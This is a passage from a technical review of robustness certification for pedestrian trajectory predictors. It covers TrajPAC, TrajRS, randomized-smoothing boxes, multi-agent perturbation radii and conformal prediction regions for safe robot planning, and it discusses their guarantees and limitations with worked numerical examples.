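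TrajPAC allows every coordinate in every agent's observed track to change by up to r, which is 3 cm in the main tests. Each track has eight observed positions, so moving all 16 of its coordinates by 3 cm produces a change with a Euclidean norm of 12 cm, slightly more than the 10 cm that Bahari and colleagues certify. The neighbours' tracks can change at the same time.

Within this region, TrajPAC checks two properties:

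- **Label robustness:** every prediction from the perturbed tracks has an ADE of at most s relative to the recorded future. The tests use s = 1 m.
- **Pure robustness:** every prediction from the perturbed tracks lies within s of some prediction that the model could have made from the original tracks. Here s is 0.5 m.

Pure robustness concerns only the stability of the prediction, so one can check it before the scene's outcome is known.

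For label robustness, let D(X) be the error of the prediction from perturbed tracks X. TrajPAC draws many perturbed tracks uniformly from the allowed region and runs the predictor on each. It then looks for coefficients a and b, and the smallest margin λ, such that

|D(X) − (a·X + b)| ≤ λ  for every sampled X.

The formula a·X + b is easy to maximise, because each coordinate simply moves by r in whichever direction raises the result. If X̂ is the recorded input, the upper limit on the error is

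a·X̂ + b + r(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + λ.

Suppose the formula gives 0.60 m for the recorded tracks, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 5, and λ is 0.15 m. Changes of up to 3 cm can raise the formula's value by at most 0.15 m, and adding λ brings the limit to 0.90 m. Since this is below 1 m, TrajPAC returns YES. If the limit were above 1 m, TrajPAC would search for a real violation among the samples and at the input where the formula is largest, then return NO if it found one and UNKNOWN if it didn't.

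The number of samples needed depends on how many coordinates can change. With T observed positions and N neighbours, the theorem requires

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

samples. The margin λ then holds, with confidence 1 − η, for all but a share ε of cases. At ε = η = 0.01, eight positions and three neighbours require about 13,900 samples, while 20 neighbours require about 68,300. To reduce this, TrajPAC makes a rough fit on a first batch and then refits only the most important coefficients on a second. The guarantee comes from the second batch. With 12,000 samples in that batch, the theorem allows up to 54 refitted coefficients, and with 3,000 it allows only nine.

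### Results on four predictors

The main test covers 15 pedestrians, three from each of five ETH and UCY scenes. The predictors are AgentFormer, Trajectron++, MemoNet (which compares the current track with stored past tracks), and MID (a diffusion model). Each error is the ADE of the best of 20 predictions. The sampling times below are calculated from each predictor's reported speed on a desktop computer.

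| Predictor | Samples per scene (first + second batch) | Sampling time | Mean ADE on clean tracks (m) | Label counterexamples, out of 15 | Pure counterexamples, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 30,000 + 12,000 | 13–14 minutes | 0.43 | 4 | 1 |
| MemoNet | 20,000 + 12,000 | 5–9 hours | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| AgentFormer | 30,000 + 12,000 | 43–57 minutes | 0.39 | 13 | 3 |
| MID | 4,000 + 3,000 | 14–15 hours | 0.30 | 8 | 1 |

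AgentFormer and MemoNet are almost equally accurate on clean tracks, but TrajPAC found label counterexamples for AgentFormer in 13 scenes and for MemoNet in only two. MID is the most accurate of the four models and still fails in eight scenes. Fifteen pedestrians are too few for a firm ranking, and the order may change with the data. Trajectron++ failed both tests in each of three scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset.

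Collecting the samples takes far longer than the fitting, and for MID it takes most of a day. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very efficient because the fitting takes about a second. The sampling time matters little for offline testing, but it rules out running the check on a moving robot.

Some of the failures may have little to do with input errors. The definition covers every prediction the model might draw, so one unlucky set of draws among tens of thousands counts as a counterexample, even if the correct track could also have produced it. In one UCY scene, the worst of MemoNet's random samples had an ADE of 0.81 m, while the input rated most damaging by the formula gave 0.73 m. For Trajectron++, the figures were 0.86 and 0.65 m. The predictors' own randomness probably matters more here, because if input errors caused most of the variation, the chosen input should usually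 produce at least as large an error as random inputs.

The results in the same scene also depend heavily on the threshold. At r = 3 cm, MemoNet passed with an upper limit of 0.98 m, while Trajectron++ got UNKNOWN with a limit of 1.01 m. At r = 10 cm, Trajectron++ looks considerably better, with a limit of 1.12 m compared with 1.49 m for MemoNet.

### What a YES leaves open

The TrajPAC guarantee is probabilistic in two ways. There is a 1% chance that the samples were misleading. Even if they were not, up to 1% of cases may break the margin, and an attacker would look for those cases.

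The 1% is a share of uniformly drawn perturbations, and in many dimensions uniform draws rarely come near the worst case. Suppose the error rises equally with each of the 16 coordinates in the woman's track. The worst perturbation then moves all 16 by the full 3 cm in the direction that raises the error, but 99% of random perturbations raise the error by less than about a third of that maximum. TrajPAC uses the linear formula to extrapolate from the samples to the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network follows the formula there.

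TrajPAC did better in tests than the theorem alone would suggest. Zhang and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with projected gradient descent and found no counterexample in any case where TrajPAC had returned YES. The attack also failed in the UNKNOWN cases, so TrajPAC's error limits are probably cautious. For label robustness, the limits exceed the worst sampled error by an average of 0.20 to 0.38 m, depending on the predictor, which is a lot when the threshold is 1 m.

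Bahari and colleagues object that the linear model depends on the noise distribution used to fit it. This objection is stronger than their others, about the number of samples and the probabilistic results, which apply in part to their own method. A correct smoothed bound holds everywhere within R, whereas a TrajPAC guarantee can have exceptions even when the sampling went well.

TrajPAC still has one clear advantage over smoothing because it examines the base predictor unchanged. A team that wants to deploy that predictor learns little about it from a smoothing certificate.

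The coefficients also show which observations the predictor depends on. The pedestrian's own latest positions usually have the largest coefficients, much as in the constant-velocity predictor. In one scene, MemoNet was most sensitive to neighbours walking towards the pedestrian, while Trajectron++ was most sensitive to two walking away. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity to people walking away, since defenders are more likely to watch people who are approaching.

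### TrajRS: accuracy as a yes-or-no question

TrajRS, published in June 2026, uses smoothing to certify accuracy. For each noisy copy of the woman's track, it checks whether the prediction lies within s metres of her true path. Each prediction is therefore classed as "close enough" or "too far", so the classifier result of Cohen and colleagues applies directly. TrajRS counts the "close enough" predictions, computes a lower confidence bound p on their true share, and certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) if p is above one half.

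In the main experiments s is 2 m, and TrajRS uses 10,000 noisy copies for each of 500 test samples. Suppose σ is 0.3 m and 9,000 of the 10,000 predictions are within 2 m of the truth. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so the radius is 0.37 m. For any change to her track with a norm below 0.37 m, more than half of the noisy predictions will still be within 2 m of the truth. Certifying a radius of 0.1 m would require a p of only 0.63.

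This guarantee applies to a majority of the noisy predictions, not to every one, and it also limits their median. If more than half of the predicted end points are within 2 m of the true one, the median of each coordinate is within 2 m of its true value, so the median point is at most 2.83 m from the true end point.

TrajRS offers two certificates for predictors that output several possible futures. One requires only the best of k predictions to be within s of the true path, and the other requires all predictions to be. A predictor that draws at random has no complete list to check, so "all" means at least 99% of draws. A robot that draws 20 futures at a time could therefore get at least one prediction outside s in up to 18% of cases.

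As with the usual best-of-k score, evenly spread guesses can pass the best-of-k certificate when k is large and s is 2 m. Circles of radius 2 m around 19 well-placed points cover a disc of radius 7.2 m, which is as far as someone can walk in 4.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s. A predictor that returned these 19 end points for every input would always have one within 2 m of where that pedestrian ends up. Noise could not change its output, so it would pass on every noisy copy of the input and earn the largest radius the method can give. It would fail the certificate that requires every prediction to be close, which is much closer to what a planner needs if it must account for every predicted future.

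### The ceiling on the radius

The largest possible radius depends only on σ, the number of noisy copies n, and the confidence level. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies pass, the true probability of passing could be below 100%. A two-sided 99.9% confidence interval puts its lower bound at 0.0005^(1/1000), or 99.24%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9924) is 2.43, even a perfectly stable predictor cannot get a radius above 2.43σ.

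| Noisy copies, n | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45σ | 0.44 m |
| 1,000 | 2.43σ | 0.73 m |
| 10,000 | 3.17σ | 0.95 m |
| 100,000 | 3.79σ | 1.14 m |

The TrajRS results for n = 1,000 repeatedly give radii of 0.73 and 7.29, which are the ceilings for σ = 0.3 and σ = 3. The larger σ is presumably for data measured in pixels. A radius at the ceiling shows that every noisy copy passed, but it doesn't show how much more error the predictor could have tolerated, so two predictors with the same radius may differ in robustness. Using ten times as many copies would raise the ceiling by less than σ. A larger σ would raise it proportionally but could make the predictions worse.

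The ceiling also affects the certified safety rate, the share of test scenes in which the method certifies the required accuracy at a given radius. With σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 copies, this rate is always zero for radii above 0.73 m. Below that, it depends heavily on s and on whether one prediction or all of them must be close to the true path. A rate reported without these settings is of little use for judging a predictor.

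### Using the certified box instead

The box from median smoothing can also certify accuracy once the true path is known. Bahari and colleagues measure the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the box and call it Certified-FDE. If the box is correct, the final error cannot exceed this distance under any perturbation within R. Unlike TrajRS, this approach needs no threshold s, because it gives a distance for each scene.

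At R = 0.1 m, smoothed EqMotion has an average FDE of 1.14 m and a Certified-FDE of 2.07 m, compared with 1.23 m and 2.0 m for smoothed D-Pool. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. These figures are weak evidence for that, because the two models do not seem to have been smoothed equally. Smoothing raised D-Pool's FDE by 8% but EqMotion's by only 2%. When EqMotion is smoothed enough to have an FDE of 1.2 m, its FBD falls from about 1 m to 0.78 m, so its Certified-FDE would probably also fall below 2 m.

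Certified-FDE, label robustness and the TrajRS radius all require the woman's true future path, which a robot doesn't know when it must decide whether to brake. Engineers can use these measures to grade a predictor on recorded scenes, find the scenes where it fails, and estimate how often it would pass in similar scenes. But a radius of 0.37 m in one recorded encounter does not apply to the next, and a moving vehicle cannot compute a new radius in time to use it as a warning.

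## What changes when every agent's observed track may be wrong?

Sensors that misplace the woman by ten centimetres can misplace the man too. The basic smoothed predictor adds noise only to her track, so an error in the man's track can push her prediction outside its box. Two studies of smoothing for vehicles share this limitation. Schumann and colleagues add noise only to the track of the vehicle whose path they predict, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) does the same.

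Bahari and colleagues extended their method by adding noise to every agent's track. With five agents, each noisy copy contains 90 random numbers instead of 18. The percentile formula stays the same because it depends only on R/σ. For a given R and σ, the box therefore grows only if the noisy predictions spread out more.

The predictions for the noisy copies spread out more when the predictor uses the man's track. At σ = 0.2 m, the noise changes the man's latest displacement relative to the woman's with a standard deviation of 0.40 m in each direction, or 1 m/s at one observation every 0.4 seconds. Their true closing speed is about 2.5 m/s, so in some copies the man seems to be rushing at her, and in others he is barely getting closer. The denoiser removes some of this noise, but the rest can still change the predicted time or direction of her sidestep.

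### The one direct comparison

When Bahari and colleagues compared the two settings for smoothed EqMotion at the same FDE of 1.13 m, adding noise to all tracks raised FBD from 0.99 to 1.21 m. If the boxes are similar in shape, their area grows by about half. Bahari and colleagues attribute the increase to the dependence between agents, which makes the prediction change more when all of them are perturbed.

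This is an average for one predictor, and it doesn't separate crowded scenes from nearly empty ones. The paper doesn't give σ for either setting. Noise on more tracks would probably raise FDE, so Bahari and colleagues may have used a smaller σ in the all-agents setting to keep FDE at 1.13 m. A smaller σ makes the boxes larger, so interaction may not explain the whole increase.

The paper also leaves unclear how much error the larger box allows for. It sets R to 0.1 m throughout but doesn't say whether all agents share the 0.1 m or each has its own. The published algorithm computes the percentiles directly from R/σ, with no adjustment for the number of agents, which implies that they share it. The reported increase is only 22%, which also suggests a shared allowance. Allowing two agents 0.1 m each would require a joint radius of 0.141 m. If the noisy predictions were normally distributed and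 σ stayed the same, this larger radius alone would widen the box by 41%, even if the man's track had no effect on the woman's prediction.

### Dividing the radius among agents

If M agents share a radius R, the squares of their individual errors can add up to at most R². One agent's error can be as large as R if the other tracks are correct. If all the errors are equal, each can be at most R/√M. For example, if five agents share a radius of 0.1 m, each can have an error of 4.5 cm over its whole track, or 1.5 cm at each of nine positions.

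If each of M agents may have an error of 0.1 m, the joint radius must be 0.1 × √M metres. The table shows how this radius affects the upper edge of the box at σ = 0.2 m. The last column shows which of 100 sorted predictions to use for 99.9% confidence in that one edge.

| Agents | Joint radius (m) | Exact upper percentile | Value to take out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 69.1 | 84th |
| 2 | 0.141 | 76.0 | 89th |
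| 5 | 0.224 | 86.8 | 97th |
| 10 | 0.316 | 94.3 | none |

With ten agents, even the largest of the 100 values falls below the true percentile about 0.3% of the time, which is too often for 99.9% confidence. With five agents and normally distributed predictions, the exact box is 2.24 times as wide as it would be at a joint radius of 0.1 m. If the published FBD of 1.21 m is for a joint radius of 0.1 m, allowing each of five agents an error of 0.1 m would raise it to roughly 2.7 m. A square box with that FBD is 3.8 m wide, which is too wide to be much use to a robot on a pavement.

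Adding more noise can keep the percentiles unchanged, but for five agents σ would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.45 m. That is above the highest value Bahari and colleagues used and would reduce accuracy. Figueiredo and colleagues list this link between radius and noise as a limitation of their method.

The joint radius also covers errors in a single track that are larger than the intended 0.1 m. For five agents, a radius of 0.224 m includes an error of 0.224 m in the man's track alone. This makes the certified bound looser than necessary. For example, suppose a linear predictor computes the woman's position from her own track with weights of norm 2.92, as in the nine-position average, and from the man's track with weights of norm 1. If each track can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the prediction can move by at most 0.1 × (2.92 + 1) = 0.39 m. The certificate multiplies the joint radius for two agents,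 0.141 m, by the norm of all the weights together, 3.09, which gives a bound of 0.44 m.

Unequal noise can close this gap. The smoothing proof still works if σ differs between tracks, as long as each error is divided by the σ of its own track. R/σ then becomes

√(r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + … ),

where rᵢ is the error allowed for agent i. With σ = 0.2 m for the woman and 0.34 m for the man, the bound in the linear example falls to the true worst case of 0.39 m. The man gets more noise because his track matters less to her prediction. For a neural network, the coefficients that TrajPAC fits could help a designer choose the noise levels.

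### What a TrajRS radius covers

Zhang and colleagues' TrajRS adds noise to every agent's track, but its definitions and its theorem use "radius" differently. The definitions allow every track to change by up to r at the same time, while the theorem limits the norm of the combined change to all tracks. The theorem is valid, but in a scene with N neighbours, a certified radius R covers simultaneous changes of only up to R/√(N + 1) per track.

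For example, the radius of 0.73 m that appears repeatedly in the TrajRS results allows each track an error of 0.33 m if there are four neighbours and 0.16 m if there are 20. The text before the definitions describes r as a limit on each observed position, but the formula applies it to the whole track. With eight observed positions and four neighbours, 0.73 m allows 0.12 m per position.

This affects the certified safety rate, which counts the scenes that reach a given joint radius. A joint radius of 0.4 m allows 0.28 m per track with one neighbour but only 0.09 m with 20, and both scenes count equally. Comparing two predictors on the same scenes is still fair, but a fair comparison between a busy dataset and a quiet one requires first dividing the radii by √(N + 1).

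### Certifying that two predictions stay apart

Boxes for both agents can show whether their predicted paths stay apart. The procedure adds noise to all tracks and uses the same noisy copies to compute both agents' boxes at each step. A predictor that forecasts one agent at a time has to run twice on every copy.

Both boxes must hold for the same set of perturbations. If the woman's box allowed only for errors in her track and the man's box only for errors in his, an error in his track could push her prediction out of her box. The predicted paths could then meet even though the boxes don't touch.

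Suppose that at step 6 the woman's box runs from 2.6 to 3.4 m in the forward direction and from 0.3 to 0.9 m sideways. The man's box runs from 2.9 to 3.7 m forward and from −0.8 to −0.1 m sideways. The boxes overlap in the forward direction, so the gap there is zero, and the sideways gap is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 m. In general, the smallest possible distance between two points, one in each box, is

√(forward gap² + sideways gap²),

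which is 0.4 m here. If this distance exceeds the required separation at all twelve steps, no allowed perturbation can bring the smoothed predictions too close at any of those steps.

The two people could still collide between steps, because they get about a metre closer every 0.4 seconds. To check this, one can compute the range of the man's positions relative to the woman at each step, which is also a box. If the predicted paths are straight between steps, the relative position stays within the smallest convex shape that contains two successive boxes. This shape has to stay farther from zero than the required separation.

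The number of tests grows quickly with the number of agents and modes. Five agents form ten pairs, and if a predictor gives 20 modes for each agent separately, each pair has 400 combinations to test. A joint predictor with 20 modes for the whole scene has only 20 per pair.

Chiang and colleagues used a similar worst-case test for object detection. They certified each corner coordinate separately, then checked all 16 combinations of the certified limits for the smallest overlap with the true box. This test is safe but can be too strict, because there may be no single perturbation that produces the worst combination. The separation test has the same weakness. It assumes that the woman's prediction can reach the edge of her box nearest the man while his reaches the edge nearest her, even if this would take two different perturbations. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness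 Certification* (2022) uses the term "collective robustness" for the question of whether one perturbed input can attack several outputs at once.

### Correcting for many bounds at once

If the percentiles were exact, the boxes could be combined without any correction, for any number of agents, steps and coordinates. Each edge would hold for every perturbation within R, so all the edges would hold at once for any such perturbation.

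Each sampled edge has some chance of being wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. This rule, called the union bound, holds even if the errors are related, so the same noisy copies can serve all the agents.

Five agents, twelve steps, two coordinates and two edges per coordinate make 240 edges. For 99.9% confidence in all of them, each edge can have a failure probability of at most 0.1%/240, or about 0.0004%. With 100 samples sorted from smallest to largest, σ = 0.2 m and a joint radius of 0.1 m, each upper edge is the 89th value and each lower edge is the 12th. For the woman's 48 edges alone, they were the 88th and the 13th, so adding four agents moves each edge outward by only one place.

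The larger joint radius widens the box much more. If each of the five agents is allowed an error of 0.1 m, the box's edges have to be the smallest and largest of the 100 sampled values. For normally distributed predictions, this makes the box about 2.2 times as wide as the exact one. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the corrected box would be less than 7% wider than the exact one.

Figueiredo and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by treating the whole predicted path as one object. Their predictor returns 40 numbers, and a noisy run counts as inside a region only if all 40 fall within that region's limits. They group the predictions into clusters, one for each kind of behaviour. Each cluster needs only three probability bounds, two for its share of the runs and one for its region. The method divides the allowed failure probability equally among all these bounds.

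They also draw the regions from one batch of noisy runs and use a second batch to count the predictions that fall inside, because a region drawn around a set of predictions naturally contains many of them. The sorted-list method doesn't need a second batch if the positions in the list are fixed in advance.

Counting whole paths would also work for medians, because if more than half of the noisy runs stay inside a region, the median of every coordinate does too. However, the region has to be larger. At R/σ = 0.5, it must contain 69.1% of complete paths, while an interval certified separately for one coordinate contains only the middle 38.3% of that coordinate's values.

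These corrections cover only one set of observations. A robot that computes new boxes every 0.4 seconds produces 9,000 sets an hour. At 99.9% confidence per set, up to nine of them could be wrong on average. A wrong box doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but guaranteeing an hour of operation would require a much smaller failure probability for each set.

### Smoothing the distance instead

The distance between the two predictions can also be smoothed directly. TrajRS does something close to this when it checks the distance between each noisy prediction and the true path. This check would become a test of separation if it replaced the true path with the man's predicted path and required the distance to be large rather than small. The test would not need the true path, so a robot could use it in a live scene. The bounds below are derived from the smoothing theorem and are not a published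 result for trajectory prediction.

For each noisy copy, let D be the smallest predicted distance between the woman and the man over all twelve steps. The median of D is a smoothed output, so at R/σ = 0.5 no allowed perturbation can push it below the 30.9th percentile of D over noisy copies of the measured tracks. Each pair needs only this one bound, instead of 96 box edges.

Smoothing the distance between two people directly can also give a tighter bound than using a separate box around each prediction. Suppose a nine-position average predicts that they will be 1 m apart sideways, and each person's prediction depends only on their own track. With a shared radius of 0.1 m, each box extends 0.29 m towards the other person, so the boxes guarantee a separation of 0.42 m. But the predictions can't both move 0.29 m at once, because each movement would use the whole radius. A shared perturbation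 can reduce the distance by at most 0.41 m, so smoothing the sideways distance directly guarantees 0.59 m. The advantage disappears if the same perturbation can move both predictions towards each other by the full amount.

Smoothing the distance also helps when people can pass on either side. Suppose a joint predictor has both people keep left in half of the noisy runs and both keep right in the other half, always passing 1 m apart. The boxes for their separate positions each cover both sides, so they overlap. But the distance is 1 m in every run, so its certified bound is 1 m.

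A large median distance doesn't show that the median paths stay apart. Suppose they meet at one step, where each coordinate of the relative position varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The median distance at that step is 0.59 m, and the certificate guarantees at least 0.43 m. This separation comes entirely from the noise, because distance is never negative and so deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out.

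A low percentile of the distance is safer to use than the median. The theorem of Chiang and colleagues covers any percentile. At R/σ = 0.5, the 5th percentile after a perturbation can't be lower than the 1.6th percentile before it. In the same example, the guaranteed distance is only 0.09 m, which correctly indicates danger. A low percentile requires more samples, because the smallest of 100 values lies below the true 1.6th percentile only 80% of the time. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes at least 429 noisy runs.

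## Which bounds contain the path that agents will actually take?

Unlike smoothing certificates, conformal regions and reachable sets bound the woman's true path, and a robot can compute both before she walks it. A conformal region, sized using a predictor's past errors, contains her true position with a chosen probability. A reachable set contains every position she could reach under stated limits on her motion, regardless of the predictor's output.

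### From past errors to a region

Conformal prediction needs a trained predictor and a calibration set of recorded scenes that were not used in training. Each calibration scene gets a score that grows with the prediction error. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use the distance between the predicted and true positions as the score.

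Suppose there are 99 calibration scenes and the score is the error at step 12. If the 95th smallest score is 2.6 m, the conformal region in a new scene is a circle of radius 2.6 m around the predicted final position. It contains the woman's true final position with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with K calibration scenes and an allowed failure probability δ, the radius is the pth smallest score, where

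p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If p is larger than K, there are too few scenes and the radius is infinite.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The new scene's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. The argument holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors. Scenes drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but successive moments of one walk usually aren't, because an error at one moment tends to persist at the next.

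The 95% is an average over scenes. If people walk straight on in 90% of scenes and turn in the other 10%, a region that always contains the straight paths but contains the turning paths only half the time still averages 95%, even though the turns may matter most for avoiding collisions.

The 95% coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set gives a radius that is too small, and that radius is then used for every later scene. With 1,000 calibration scenes, the formula picks the 951st score. To be 99% sure that the radius covers at least 95% of future scenes, one would need about the 966th score, by the same binomial calculation that corrects the sampled edges of a smoothed box.

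If the calibration tracks come from the robot's own detector and tracker, the region allows for the usual errors of both, but not for an attacker's perturbations, which would not appear in the calibration scenes.

### How a planner keeps clear

Lindemann and colleagues put the regions into a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again from new observations. The controller keeps the robot at least the required separation plus the region's radius from each predicted position. For example, if the required separation is 0.5 m and the radius is 0.3 m, the robot stays at least 0.8 m from the predicted position. As long as the woman is within 0.3 m of that position, she is at least 0.5 m from the robot.

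The guarantee for a whole run uses only the regions for one step ahead, because the robot never carries out more than one step of a plan. The regions for later steps still constrain the plan, which makes the robot less likely to run out of safe options. The theorem assumes that at every step the planner finds a plan that satisfies all the constraints.

In the first test, the ORCA simulator generated scenes with three pedestrians. With 2,000 calibration scenes and a guaranteed coverage of 95%, the regions contained all three pedestrians at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test scenes (99.6%), so the regions were larger than necessary.

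The second test put a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the separation requirement in one of 100 runs, and the theorem would allow five. However, Lindemann and colleagues had changed the method in ways that the theorem doesn't cover. They let the planner break a constraint, with a penalty, when it found no other plan. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run. They also calibrated for 30 steps, although each run had 60. With 1,500 calibration scenes, this let them use the second-largest recorded error as the radius instead of the largest. The result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the theorem.

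### Covering several agents at every step

A planner needs all its regions to hold at once. With five agents and twelve steps, there are 60 distances that could exceed their radius. One way to keep the total failure probability at or below 5% is to limit each distance's to 5%/60, or 1 in 1,200. The formula then gives a finite radius only if (K + 1)/1,200 is at least 1, which requires at least 1,199 calibration scenes.

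An alternative is to give each scene a single score, the largest error over all agents and steps. If this maximum is within the radius, all 60 errors are too. The full 5% failure probability now applies to this one score, so (K + 1)/20 must be at least 1, and 19 scenes are enough.

At these minimum sizes, both methods use the largest errors in the calibration set, so a radius from 19 scenes is valid but could change a lot with a different 19. With 1,199 scenes, the single score uses the 1,140th smallest maximum, while splitting the error still uses the largest recorded error for each agent and step. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also warns that splitting the error over many time steps makes the bounds too loose to be practical.

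A plain maximum makes the regions at early steps larger than necessary, because the large errors at late steps determine the radius at every step. If the 95% radius is 3 m, even the region for the next 0.4 seconds has a radius of 3 m. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) divides each error by a constant for its agent and step before taking the maximum. If the constants are 0.1 m at step 1 and 1.2 m at step 12, and the 95% limit on the scaled maximum is 2.5, the radii are 0.25 m and 3 m. The guarantee holds for any positive constants that are not tuned on the calibration scenes, but good constants give smaller regions.

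The maximum also tends to grow with the number of people, so a radius calibrated on scenes with two pedestrians would be too small for a crowd of ten. If the calibration set mixes quiet and busy scenes, the region will probably fail more often than the stated rate in busy scenes and less often in quiet ones.

Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, split the error differently. They assume that agents act independently of each other, given what has happened so far. The regions for N agents then fail with a total probability of at most γ if each fails with a probability of at most

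α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N).

For five agents and a total allowed error of 5%, assuming independence gives each agent 1.02%, compared with 1% from simple division. The gain is tiny for such a strong assumption. The woman's and the man's next moves may well depend on each other when they choose sides to pass, and simple division remains valid in that case.

### When the robot's plan changes what people do

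The main objection to using conformal regions in planning is that people react to the robot. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how others move, and they suggest that this is roughly true of a cautious car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. Recordings of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a new scene in which the car accelerates.

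Recording new scenes with the actual car doesn't solve the problem, because the new recordings change the radius, which changes the plan, which changes how pedestrians behave. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The car-at-a-junction test could not have revealed it, because the pedestrians followed prerecorded paths.

One reply is to adjust the regions during operation. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, compare each prediction with what the agent then does. If the target failure rate is δ, the method changes its working failure probability δₜ after each step by the rule

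δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the agent left the region and 0 if it didn't, and γ is now a learning rate. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095 and so tends to enlarge the next region. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

This works without exchangeability, but it guarantees only the average coverage over time, and only for predictions one step ahead. If δₜ starts at 0.05, the guaranteed average after T steps is 95% minus 6/T. That is 94% after 600 steps, or four minutes at one step every 0.4 seconds, but only 45% over the twelve steps of a single encounter. Even when the average is high, misses may occur at the worst moments, such as when somebody steps in front of the robot.

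Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two failure rates. The planner found a feasible plan in 81% to 84% of runs, and in those runs the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2% to 100% of the time. Two older methods avoided it every time and found feasible plans more often, but they kept the drone farther away. The test shows that the regions adapt to changing prediction errors, but it doesn't show that they work with people who respond to the drone, because a frisbee doesn't.

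Another reply, distributionally robust conformal prediction, makes the region large enough for a limited shift between calibration and use. In one version, which Rahaman and colleagues use, every score may rise by up to ε, and a share ρ of scenes may change in any way at all. If ρ is 2% and the target is 95%, one takes the radius that covers 97% of calibration scenes and adds ε. (With a small calibration set, the correction for sample size comes on top.)

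Unlike the adaptive average, this guarantee applies to each new scene. But somebody has to choose ε and ρ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real shift is larger than they allow. Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the shift small by generating calibration data that matches current conditions. The robot observes something that affects how people move, such as traffic density, and a diffusion model produces artificial scenes to match. The robust margin then only has to cover the difference between artificial and real scenes. In their simulations, the original method of Lindemann and colleagues led to more safety violations after a shift.

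*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes the crowd's reaction to the robot in the calibration. The robot first plans as if the predictions were correct. It then simulates how a crowd would react to that plan and uses the prediction errors in the simulation to set the radii for a new plan. The robot can repeat this several times before it moves.

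They compared three methods in 100 simulated runs with ten people. The table gives results for replanning after every five steps and after every step. Coverage is the share of cases in which a person stayed inside the regions for all five predicted steps, and the target for each method was at least 75%. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal without a collision.

| Calibration | Coverage, five steps | Success, five steps | Coverage, one step | Success, one step |
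|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, without the robot | 85% | 99% | 82% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 91% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Interaction-aware | 93% | 98% | 90% | 97% |

Calibrating without the robot gave the lowest coverage, as expected from the objection, but it still averaged above 75%. Higher coverage didn't lead to more successful runs. When the robot planned at every step, the method with the highest coverage had the lowest success rate, although differences of a few runs in 100 could be chance. Huang and colleagues point out that large regions can leave the planner with no feasible plan, and their robot then reuses an earlier one. A robot that used ORCA's avoidance rules and no conformal regions also succeeded in 99% of runs.

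The interaction-aware method had an advantage in this test because ORCA controlled the simulated people in both the calibration and test runs. Real people may react differently, and an inaccurate simulator would bring back the original problem. The guarantee also requires the plan and the simulated reactions to converge. For all ten people over all five steps, the lower bound on the safety probability is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A joint guarantee of 95% would require a failure probability of at most 0.1% for each person and step.

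### Coverage under a bounded perturbation

Adversarially robust conformal prediction extends the coverage of a conformal region to worst-case perturbations of the input. If no allowed perturbation can raise the score by more than M, adding M to the calibrated radius preserves the coverage. The coverage probability is over randomly drawn scenes, and the guarantee holds for every allowed perturbation of the scene drawn.

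Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply this to trajectories, but their perturbation is the change in other agents' movement when the robot changes its plan, rather than an error in the observed tracks. They assume that no other agent's path moves by more than β times the largest change in the robot's controls. For example, suppose the radius is 1.2 m under the current plan and β is 0.5 m per m/s² of acceleration. If the next plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², a pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.2 m, so a radius of 1.4 m is safe for the new plan. The robot then runs the new plan, collects new data, and calibrates again.

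This removes the circularity without a simulator, but it needs a value of β that holds for real people. A pedestrian may cross at one car speed and wait at a slightly higher one, which changes her later positions by metres. A β large enough to cover that would allow only very small changes of plan. By its formula, the method also needs at least 922 runs under each plan for a 5% failure probability and a 1% chance that the calibration data are misleading.

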